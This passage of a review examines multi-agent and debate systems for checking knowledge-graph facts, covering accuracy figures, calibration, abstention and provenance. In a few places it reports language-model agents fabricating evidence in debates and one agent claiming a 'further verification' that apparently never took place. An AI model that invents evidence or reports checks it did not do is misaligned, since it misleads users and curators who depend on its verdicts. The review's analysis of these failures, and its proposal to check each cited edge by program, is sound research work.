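| Different evidence, no discussion | 73.0% | 71.0% |
| Discussion, but all four agents have the same kind of edges | 69.2–72.2% | 69.2–70.0% |
| Discussion without the graph | 70.2% | 68.0% |
| One Llama2 model alone | 74.2% | 71.0% |

About 30% of the triples were false, so a system that accepted every triple would score about 70%. Only the full system did much better than that on WN18RR. Discussion seems to have helped when the agents had different evidence, but four agents with the same kind of evidence gained nothing by talking.

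The size of the gain is less certain because the reduced versions were probably tested on fewer triples than the full system. Their accuracies are all multiples of 0.2 points, as they would be on a test of 500 triples, but the full system's scores of 77.48% and 82.83% could not come from a test of that size. On 500 triples, chance alone can move a score by about four points, which is almost the whole gain on FB15K and a third of the gain on WN18RR.

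MAKGED's lead over earlier methods on WN18RR is also smaller than reported. Li and colleagues report that it beat the previous best by 0.73 points on FB15K and 6.62 points on WN18RR, but the larger figure is its lead over a method called CCA. KG-BERT, another method in the same table, scored 81.6% on WN18RR, 1.2 points below MAKGED.

One example comes from a graph owned by the phone company China Mobile. The triple (Huawei Honor 10, network support, 5G) is false, because the phone supports only 4G. The four agents were split two to two at first. One wrote that its data listed the Honor 10 among the devices supported by 5G. Another later replied that 5G needs suitable hardware, such as the Kirin 990 processor, and that the Honor 10 has a Kirin 970. In the last round, the mistaken agent wrote that "further verification" had shown its data to be wrong, and all four agents rejected the triple.

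The point about the processor is a real rebuttal, which R2D2's agents could not have made. But MAKGED has no step for looking anything up between rounds, so the "further verification" probably never happened. It is also unclear where the mistaken agent got its data. It may have invented the list of devices, or the graph may also have stored the false claim in reverse, as an edge from 5G to the Honor 10. MAKGED removes the debated triple from the agents' evidence but not a reversed copy, so the agent may have been citing the claim in support of itself.

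### Debates with and without sides

Some graph systems use debate to answer questions rather than to check triples. *Debate on Graph* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2025) addresses questions that take several steps through a graph. The system tries to answer after each step, and a team of models in different roles debates how to simplify what remains of the question. None of the models defends a fact as true or false. In an earlier version of the paper (2024), combining step-by-step answering with one round of debate raised accuracy by an average of 13.0 points over six sets of questions, and a second round added 1.9 points.

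*Debate over Mixed-knowledge* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2025) pairs an agent that searches Freebase with one that searches Wikipedia. The system splits a question into parts, which both agents answer separately. After each part, a judge model reads their answers and reasoning, combines them and rewrites the next part. On 200 new questions about facts missing from Freebase, the system was right 84.5% of the time, compared with 49.5% for the best rival that used Freebase. But the researchers wrote these questions from Wikipedia, which their text agent could search and the rivals could not. That access, rather than debate, probably explains most of the gap.

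*Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) checks claims written in ordinary language. One agent searches a stored copy of Wikipedia and the other searches the web. Each decides whether the evidence supports the claim, reads the other's answer and searches again. A judge model decides only if they still disagree after three rounds, and it sees the full debate. With GPT-4o-mini, the system averaged 71% on four sets of 200 claims. Two agents with the same search tool averaged 63%, and two with no tool averaged 52%. As in MAKGED, agents with different evidence did better. Letting them rewrite their searches in response to each other added 0 to 2.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance on 200 claims.

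In *Adjudicator* (You and Paul, 2025), three language models check whether an online shop has put a product in the right category. The knowledge graph is the shop's tree of categories. In the main experiment, the models vote in parallel without reading each other's reasons, although *Adjudicator* describes them as debating. Their votes count for 1, 2 and 0.5, and the system reports an error when the votes for "error" add up to at least 2. The model whose vote counts for 2 always decides the outcome, because it can reach that total alone and the other two together have only 1.5.

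That agent's main evidence is the distance in the tree between the product's current category and its true one. The published algorithm takes the true category as an input, which nobody checking a real label would have. Adjudicator's F1 score of 0.99 (a combined measure of how many errors it finds and how often its flags are correct) is therefore weak evidence that debate helps or that the system would work in practice. A more useful finding is that, in an early version with neutral instructions, the agents found no errors because they tended to confirm the existing label. They began to find errors only after You and Paul told them to be sceptical, which is a practical reason to make at least one agent argue against a claim.

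*ART* (Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) assigns sides by having a language model write one argument for a claim and one against it. A judge model rates each argument on its own and decides which of the two is stronger, and each argument's strength combines its rating with the result of that comparison. The strengths then move the claim's score up or down. For example, if the score starts at 0.5 and the supporting argument has a strength of 0.8 and the attacking one 0.4, the final score is 0.5 + (0.8 − 0.4) × 0.5 = 0.7, and the claim counts as true. The arguments come from the model's own knowledge and don't have to cite anything.

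| System | What it decides | Assigned sides | Evidence | Who decides, and from what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | Whether a triple is true | Yes | Paths in the graph | A trained judge, from six paths |
| MAKGED | Whether a triple is true | No | Edges around the subject and object | The agents by majority, or a summarizer that reads the discussion |
| Debate on Graph | The answer to a question | No | Triples from the graph | The models that answer the question, from the triples retrieved |
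| Debate over Mixed-knowledge | The answer to a question | No | Triples and Wikipedia passages | A judge, from both agents' answers and reasoning |
| Adjudicator | Whether a category is right | No | Category tree and product description | A weighted vote |
| Tool-MAD | Whether a written claim is true | No | Wikipedia and web pages | The agents if they agree, otherwise a judge that sees the full history |
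| ART | Whether a written claim is true | Yes | The model's own arguments | A formula, from a judge's ratings and comparisons |

None of the language-model systems has one model defend a triple and another attack it while requiring paths from the graph as evidence. Their results therefore don't show how well a version of R2D2 that used language models would work.

### Invented edges

A language model can search a graph as R2D2's agents do, by choosing among existing edges. The graph agent in Debate over Mixed-knowledge, for instance, retrieves a node's relations from the database and picks the relevant ones. But when a model writes its argument in sentences, it can make claims that the edges it retrieved don't support.

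The risk is greatest when models are trying to win. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models debate whether another model's answer contained a mistake. When each debater had a side to defend, the most common faults in the transcripts were fabricated evidence and overconfident claims.

A program can catch an invented edge without understanding the argument. For each path that a model cites, the program would confirm that:

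- the graph contains every triple in the path
- each triple starts where the previous one ended
- the path starts at the subject of the claim
- the path doesn't include the claim itself or a reversed copy of it

If a model cites (Michael Jordan, plays for, Chicago Bulls) and (Chicago Bulls, team of, NBA), the program accepts the path. If it cites an edge from Jordan to the Baseball Hall of Fame, the program finds no such edge and rejects the path. The last test would also have shown whether the mistaken agent in the Honor 10 discussion was citing the claim as evidence for itself.

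The program has to compare entities by their identifiers in the graph, not their names, because two entities can share a name, as the two Giants teams do. Debate over Mixed-knowledge lists the entities with the most similar names and lets a language model choose among them. If the model chooses wrongly, a path can pass every test and still be about the wrong team.

When a model cites an edge that is missing from the graph, the judge should ignore the citation rather than count it for the other side, because under the open-world assumption a missing edge doesn't make the model's statement false.

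A model can use a genuine edge to support a false statement. For example, it could correctly cite Jordan's time with the Chicago White Sox and add that he never played another sport professionally. The program would accept the edge without catching the false claim, so the judge needs to see the edge as well as the model's account of it.

Evidence from text is harder to check unless the models quote it word for word. Tool-MAD splits each answer into separate statements and asks a language model whether each one follows from the retrieved pages. If three out of four do, the answer gets a faithfulness score of 0.75, just above the required 0.7. So an answer can pass with an unsupported statement in it, and the checking model can also make mistakes. *From Extraction to Governed Memory* (2026) applies a similar check earlier, while agents are building a graph from documents. The agents vote on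 and debate candidate triples, and a later step drops those that the source text doesn't support.

### A judge that already knows

R2D2's judge doesn't see who the claim is about. A language model that reads the claim in words may be able to answer without any paths. SHARP's language model did slightly better from memory alone than R2D2 did with paths, though on a different test.

Liu and colleagues' experiments show that access to the graph can matter little. On the CWQ question set, their system with the model DeepSeek-v3 was right 73.3% of the time with the complete graph, and 62.0% of the time after the researchers removed 40% of the triples that led to the answers. DeepSeek-v3 with no graph still got 54.3%. It also answered 51% of the questions about facts missing from Freebase, because a model's training data can include facts too recent to be in an old graph.

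Some designers deliberately let models use what they learned in training. When an agent in Debate over Mixed-knowledge finds no evidence, it answers from memory. In *Reasoning Court* (2025), where a judge model compares the work of several research agents, the judge can reject all their answers and write its own from the evidence and its training. Both choices make sense in a system for answering questions, but they are a problem in an experiment on debate, because the judge can reach the right verdict without using the arguments.

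Wadhwa and colleagues' results allow a direct comparison, because they also tested ART's judge, a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters, on the claims alone:

| Test | Judge alone | Judge and debaters are the same model | Smaller models debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 76.0% | 69.0% | 57.7–65.0% |
| StrategyQA (general reasoning) | 81.0% | 75.8% | 62.6–71.4% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 81.6% | 79.4% | 67.0–78.0% |

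Debate made the judge less accurate in every case. ART usually beats the smaller models working alone, as Wadhwa and colleagues emphasize, but much of that improvement probably comes from adding a larger model as judge. ART's remaining advantage is that a user can see which arguments produced the score and challenge them.

Hiding the subject's name doesn't fully solve the problem for a graph debate, because a model could recognize some of the people in R2D2's survey from their films, just as a human reader could. Researchers should therefore also record the judge's verdict when it is given the claim without any paths, and credit the debate only with improvements over that verdict.

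### Debate or a vote?

A debate between language models takes many more model calls than a single answer. Researchers could use the same number of calls to collect independent answers and take the majority. Li and colleagues did not compare MAKGED with this kind of vote, so some of its gain may come from extra computation.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, work out when debate should beat such a vote. They split the difference in accuracy into three parts:

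gain = H × R + N × C − V × D

- H is the share of questions on which at least one agent starts with the right answer but the majority is wrong, and R is the fraction of these that debate corrects.
- N is the share on which no agent starts with the right answer, and C is the fraction of these that debate gets right anyway.
- V is the share on which the majority is right, and D is the fraction of these that debate spoils.

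Suppose H is 20%, N is 10% and V is 70%. If debate corrects 30% of H and 5% of N but spoils 4% of V, the gain is 6 + 0.5 − 2.8 = 3.7 percentage points.

A triple is either true or false, so whenever the agents disagree, at least one of them has the right answer. The harder part is getting the majority to recognize that a minority has the better argument. MAKGED stops when all four agents agree, which protects a unanimous correct verdict from further discussion but also leaves a unanimous mistake uncorrected.

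Zhao and colleagues compared debates among four agents with votes over 20 independent answers, using equal amounts of computation. Averaged over eight sets of questions, ordinary debate beat voting by 3.2 points with the small model Qwen3-4B and by 1.9 points with OLMo3-7B. But most of Qwen3-4B's gain came from a single set of 60 moral questions, and OLMo3-7B did three points worse after debate on a set of mathematics problems.

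Zhao and colleagues also tested whether good arguments matter or agents just follow each other. They removed the answers from correct and incorrect explanations of equal length. The correct explanations still moved the models further towards the right answer than the incorrect ones did, which is good evidence that the content of an argument has some effect. But they do not conclude that debate is generally better than voting, because discussion can also lead a majority to abandon a right answer.

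Assigning sides to the models made results worse in Chen and colleagues' experiments. They scored systems with F2, a measure from 0 to 100 that gives extra weight to finding every mistake. In all six pairs of models, debate with assigned sides scored 2 to 57 points lower than the stronger model working alone. It also scored lower than a simple vote between the two models in every pair.

The researchers then required debaters to look for evidence their opponent had missed, concede correct points and back their claims with quotations, which a program checked word for word. The models debated only when their initial answers differed. This version beat voting in all six pairs and the stronger single model in four. It also beat repeated sampling from one model at the same cost. Because several rules changed at once, the improvement can't be credited to checked quotations alone.

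In these debates, the judge could read the material for itself and was the same model as one of the debaters. Debate has performed worst under those conditions, so the results don't rule out that assigning sides helps a judge who sees only what the debaters show. Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the failure. If debaters can send any message without penalty, a competitive debate can settle into a state where their messages carry no information about the truth and a perfectly rational judge would ignore them. That argument is weaker when a program rejects every edge that isn't in the graph, because debaters can then build a case only from stored facts.

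## What does a verdict establish about the world?

A program can confirm that the graph contains every edge cited in a debate, but that doesn't make the verdict true. A verdict could support any of three claims:

- the graph contains the edges that the agents cited
- the query triple fits the graph's patterns
- the query triple is true

Looking up the edges the agents cite settles whether the graph contains them. Whether the triple fits the patterns also depends on the rest of the graph, for example on how many people with an edge to an NBA team also have one to "basketball player". Whether the triple is true depends on the world as well, because the edges have to be correct and the case must not be an exception to the pattern.

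R2D2's accuracy mostly measures how well the judge's verdicts match the knowledge graph. Hildebrandt and colleagues took their labels from the graph, so a judge that predicted its contents perfectly would get a perfect score, even if some of those contents were false. If the graph contained a false birthplace for someone and that triple was in the test set, rejecting it would count as an error.

### Obama's birthplace

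The Obama example from Hildebrandt and colleagues shows how some of the three claims can be true while others are false. The opposing agent cites an edge that wrongly places Obama's birth in Kenya, and the judge rejects the claim that he is American.

The graph does contain an edge giving Obama's birthplace as Kenya. The verdict that he has Kenyan nationality fits the graph's patterns if most people in the graph with a Kenyan birthplace have Kenyan nationality. But the verdict is false, because Obama is American. Neither agent misreported the data, and letting them answer each other would not have corrected this, because neither could cite a Hawaiian birthplace that the graph lacks.

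The inference is also weak, because someone born in Kenya to an American parent can be an American citizen. The verdict could therefore have been wrong even if the edge had been correct.

Whether entering Hawaii as the birthplace changes the verdict depends on how the user enters it. Suppose paths don't interact, so the judge adds up their scores, and the threshold is 0.5. The opposing agent cites Kenya three times at −2 each, and the supporting agent finds three weak paths at +1 each. The total is −3, which gives a final score of 0.05. If the user adds Hawaii as one extra argument worth +2.5, the total rises to −0.5 and the final score to 0.38, so the verdict is still "false". If the user adds Hawaii to the graph, the supporting agent can cite it in all three rounds instead of the weak paths. The total is then +1.5 and the final score is 0.82, so the verdict changes. Deleting the Kenya edge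 would be better still, since other debates could otherwise cite it.

The correction comes from the user's own knowledge. A user who believed Obama was born in Kenya would have seen the same path and agreed with the wrong verdict.

### Coherence and correspondence

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation* (Shami, Marchesin and Silvello, 2026) distinguishes two ways to check a triple. Methods based on coherence test whether the triple is consistent with the graph's patterns, while methods based on correspondence test whether it agrees with outside sources, such as web pages. R2D2 tests only coherence, which is fast to check but misses errors in the graph. Correspondence is slower to check, and the result depends on the sources.

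Some errors in a knowledge graph can be found from the graph alone, because they conflict with the rest of it. If a graph lists a child as older than its parent, at least one of its edges must be wrong. Shami and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they conclude that methods which rely entirely on a graph cannot assess its accuracy. But checking for conflicts can't find an error that fits everything else in the graph, and when two edges conflict, it may not show which one to delete.

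Correspondence in this sense is also weaker than truth. A web page is another set of statements, so agreement with it is coherence with a larger collection of documents. That is still an improvement when the new documents are independent of the graph.

### Shared sources, dates and omissions

Sources are easily mistaken for independent ones. Suppose two websites each give the wrong birthplace for one person in a hundred. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about roughly one person in 10,000. If one site copied from the other, both will be wrong about one person in a hundred, and the second site adds no evidence. R2D2's judge can't tell these cases apart, because a path doesn't include the source of its edges. Listing two NBA teams for Michael Jordan protects against an error in recording one of them, but not against a web page that is wrong about both.

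Web searches have the same problem. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) collected 152,808 web documents about 10,000 subjects with Wikipedia articles. Wikipedia and Wikidata supplied 21% of the documents, and no other site supplied more than 3%. A search to check a DBpedia triple could therefore easily return the Wikipedia article the triple came from, which is not independent evidence. Shami and colleagues removed such pages from their search results, but other sites may have copied from the same article.

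Facts also change, and a plain triple has no date, which is why Margaret Thatcher's two religions caused trouble in the R2D2 survey. Ma and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a triple linked the football player Dat Nguyen to an entity for Texas A&M football in the 1930s. Their system, SHARP, rejected the triple because Nguyen was born in 1975. The test's label was "true", possibly because the link in the graph stood for a looser connection to the team, so SHARP's answer counted as a mistake even though it seems reasonable as a statement about the world. On one sample of 1,000 Wikidata triples, 13 of SHARP's 63 mistakes involved a mismatch of time or context. Ma and colleagues conclude that their accuracy figures measure agreement with the labels, "not timeless factual correctness".

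Omissions from the graph can bias verdicts even when every edge is correct. A judge trained on data like Wikipedia's 2015 lists, which had very few Nigerian actors, would learn that actors are rarely Nigerian and might reject true triples about Nigerian actors. If curators followed its verdicts, those triples would stay out of the graph, and the next judge would learn from the same gap. Hildebrandt and colleagues warn that blindly following predictions can strengthen biases in this way. Users could exclude a path that relies on a stereotype, but an actor who is missing from the graph doesn't appear in any path.

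### Checking 13,530 facts against the web

FactCheck, the benchmark that Shami and colleagues built, tests how well language models can check triples with and without outside evidence. Its 13,530 facts come from three existing datasets:

- FactBench has 2,800 facts, 54% of them true. Its creators made the false ones by altering true facts.
- The YAGO sample has 1,386 facts, 99% of them true according to crowd workers.
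- The DBpedia sample has 9,344 facts, 85% of them true according to at least three annotators each.

The researchers tested four open models with seven to nine billion parameters (Gemma2, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral) and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The models judged each fact first from memory, using three kinds of prompt, and then with evidence from the web. To find this evidence, the researchers had a language model turn the triple into a sentence and write up to ten questions about it. They searched Google for the sentence and the three most relevant questions, saved up to 100 results per search, and gave each model passages from the ten most relevant pages. They also combined the verdicts of the four open models by majority vote, with another model to break ties.

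The table gives the F1 score for finding false facts, which is high only if a model finds most of them and raises few false alarms.

| | FactBench | DBpedia | YAGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of facts that are false | 46% | 15% | 1% |
| Single model, from memory | 0.70–0.76 | 0.20–0.37 | 0.01–0.03 |
| Majority vote, from memory | 0.74–0.79 | 0.36–0.40 | 0.02 |
| Single model, with web pages | 0.80–0.90 | 0.33–0.39 | 0.02–0.03 |
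| Majority vote, with web pages | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.02 |

Web pages helped a lot on FactBench and much less elsewhere. On DBpedia, Gemma2 and Mistral were worse at recognizing true facts with web pages than from memory. Collecting the pages took about six minutes per fact.

Voting made results steadier but did not consistently beat the best single model. The four models often made the same mistakes. They split two against two on 6–9% of facts when given web pages, compared with 14–26% when answering from memory. Some of the extra agreement probably comes from reading the same pages, so it is weaker confirmation than four independent verdicts would be.

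Shami and colleagues report that Gemma2 made 207 mistakes on YAGO, which has only about 14 false facts, so nearly all the mistakes were true facts that it rejected. That total and its F1 of 0.03 imply that it caught about three of the false facts. These results seem to contradict the paper's explanation, which attributes the very low YAGO scores to a bias toward calling facts true.

The rarity of false facts explains much, but not all, of the drop from FactBench. With web pages, Gemma2 judged 90% of the FactBench facts correctly. If it had correctly judged 90% of YAGO's true facts and 90% of its false ones, its F1 would have been about 0.15. The remaining gap suggests that real errors are harder to spot than manufactured ones, though YAGO's 14 false facts are too few to be sure.

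All five models were small and already old when the results appeared in 2026. Current models would probably do better, especially from memory. But when few triples are false, any judge that sometimes rejects true ones can still be wrong in many of its rejections.

### When false triples are rare

R2D2+ had an accuracy of 76.4% on a test where half the triples were false. Suppose it is right 76.4% of the time on true and false triples alike, and that a curator runs it on 10,000 triples of which 5% are false:

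- It rejects 382 of the 500 false triples.
- It also rejects 2,242 of the 9,500 true ones.

Only 382 of its 2,624 rejections are correct, or about 15%. In general, if a is the judge's accuracy on each kind of triple and f is the share of triples that are false,

share of rejected triples that are false = af / [af + (1 − a)(1 − f)]

The table applies this formula to other values of f. *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation* (Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello, 2026) gives error rates of 9% for a sample of NELL and 15% for the DBpedia sample.

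| Share of triples that are false | False triples rejected | True triples rejected | Share of rejections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (R2D2's test) | 3,820 | 1,180 | 76% |
| 15% (DBpedia sample) | 1,146 | 2,006 | 36% |
| 9% (NELL sample) | 688 | 2,148 | 24% |
| 5% | 382 | 2,242 | 15% |
| 1% | 76 | 2,336 | 3% |

If 1% of triples were false, a curator who deleted every triple the judge rejected would lose about 31 true triples for each false one removed. Accepting every triple would give an accuracy of 99%, compared with the judge's 76.4%.

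The problem is reversed when the judge decides which new triples to add. If only 5% of the candidates a program proposes are true, about 15% of those the judge accepts will be true.

The calculation assumes that real errors are as easy to detect as corrupted triples, and FactCheck's results make that doubtful. However, a curator could lower R2D2's threshold so that it rejects fewer true triples, although it would then miss more false ones.

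### Calibration

A verdict of "true" or "false" does not show how strong the evidence is. R2D2's score is more informative, but only if it is calibrated, so that, for example, about 90% of triples scored 0.9 are true. Hildebrandt and colleagues do not report whether it is calibrated.

Kakazai (2026), in *Calibrated Multi-Agent Consensus for Knowledge Graph Validation using Open-Source LLM*, a master's thesis from Tampere University, addresses this problem in language models. When an open-source model reports 90% confidence that a triple is true, it is right far less often than that. Kakazai's system runs two agents on the same small Llama model. One retrieves evidence from outside the graph, and the other uses the part of the graph around the triple. The system calibrates each agent's score before combining them, so that an overconfident agent doesn't get too much influence. The thesis evaluates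 three standard methods, which all learn a correction from triples with known labels:

- Temperature scaling divides the raw score by a constant before turning it into a probability.
- Platt scaling multiplies the raw score by one constant and adds another.
- Isotonic regression fits a curve made of steps that never go down.

Kakazai makes the modest claim that the system is potentially effective on all three graphs tested. But the design combines coherence and correspondence, and treats the confidence of each as something to measure.

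The probability that a triple is true depends on how common false triples are in the graph, so scores calibrated on a balanced test set can be wrong for a real graph. Suppose R2D2's scores were perfectly calibrated on its balanced test set. A score of 0.2 would then mean odds of 1 to 4 that a triple is true. In a graph where 95% of triples are true, the odds before any debate are 19 to 1 instead of even, so the same evidence gives odds of 19 to 4, or a probability of 83%. Only triples with scores below 0.05 would be more likely false than true.

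### Abstention

R2D2 always gives a verdict, even when the agents find nothing relevant, as in the debate about Person 8's Armenian ethnicity, where "undecided" would be a better answer. Giordano and Razniewski use a judge model with three possible answers: the passages support the triple, contradict it, or leave it open. The judge has to answer that the triple is left open when the passages conflict.

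A triple that the judge fails to confirm may still be true. In one check, the judge confirmed 91.5% of triples taken from Wikipedia articles and only 2.2% of versions with the object swapped. That is very good performance, but if 1% of the triples in a graph were false, only about one in ten unconfirmed triples would be false at those rates. A system that treated every unconfirmed triple as false would therefore mislead its users.

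Ma and colleagues counted a refusal to answer as a mistake in SHARP's tests, but for real use they recommend that the system abstain and pass the triple to a curator when evidence is insufficient or conflicting.

R2D2 could abstain whenever its score fell in a middle range, such as 0.2 to 0.8. However, a middling score can mean that neither agent found anything useful or that both found strong evidence. In a judge that adds up path scores, 0 and 0 give the same result as +3 and −3. The system should therefore also show the score of each path, so that whoever has to resolve the case can tell which it was. Its designers would have to report how many triples it decided as well as its accuracy on them, since a judge can raise its accuracy by answering only easy cases.

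### Provenance

Provenance is a record of where a triple came from. *TRIAGE* (2026) says that provenance lets people check a triple against its cited evidence, estimate confidence from the strength of that evidence, and audit contested facts. In the Obama example, the user would see the web page behind the Kenya edge and could judge whether to trust it. The system could also avoid counting two edges from the same page as independent evidence. A date on each source would help with facts that change.

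A source can still be wrong. *TRIAGE* lists three checks for a triple: whether the source text supports it, whether it follows the graph's rules about types and relations, and whether it contradicts other triples. The edge giving Kenya as Obama's birthplace could pass all three, because the page makes that claim, Kenya is a place, and the graph has no other birthplace for Obama. Finding the mistake would require a better source.

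Adding outside evidence to the graph substantially improved SHARP's accuracy but also introduced its own errors. In one sample of 1,000 FB15k-237 triples, Ma and colleagues attribute 37 of SHARP's 128 mistakes to missing or unretrieved evidence, and 18 to accepting a triple because it was plausible.

### Choosing which triples people check

R2D2 is more useful for deciding which triples people should check first than for correcting a graph automatically. In the example with 5% false triples, reviewing the 2,624 rejections would find 382 errors, while reviewing as many randomly chosen triples would find about 131. At 1%, the figures would be 76 and 24. Most of the rejected triples would still be true, but reviewers would find about three times as many errors for the same work. They could also start with the lowest-scoring triples and stop when they ran out of time, so they wouldn't need a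 threshold.

A much simpler method might also work well. *Validating DBpedia Triple Sets for Natural Language Generation* (2026) checked about 600,000 triples and found that a small set of relations accounted for a large share of the invalid ones. Reviewers could start with those relations without running any debates. Debate would be worth running only if it found errors that this approach missed, or found them faster.

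An unreliable judge can also help people estimate a graph's overall accuracy, as long as its verdicts don't replace their own. Marchesin and colleagues found that the language model DeepSeek-V3 accepted 52% of the true triples and 18% of the false ones in the DBpedia sample. Estimating the sample's accuracy by the share of triples the model accepted would give 47%, but the actual accuracy is 85%.

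Marchesin and colleagues instead use the votes of several models to sort entities into groups with similar expected accuracy. People then check triples sampled from every group, and the estimate weights each group by its size. If the models are wrong, the groups are less uniform and people have to check more triples, but the estimate is still unbiased. On real graphs, this reduced the work of human checking by 11% to 54%. R2D2's scores could also be used to form the groups, but nobody has tested how much work that would save.

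For a reviewer, R2D2's main advantage over a score alone is the paths that the agents cite. In the debate about Obama's nationality, the judge reaches the wrong verdict, but the reviewer can find a false edge about his birthplace, a different triple from the one under debate. Correcting that edge would also improve the evidence in any later debate where an agent might have cited it.
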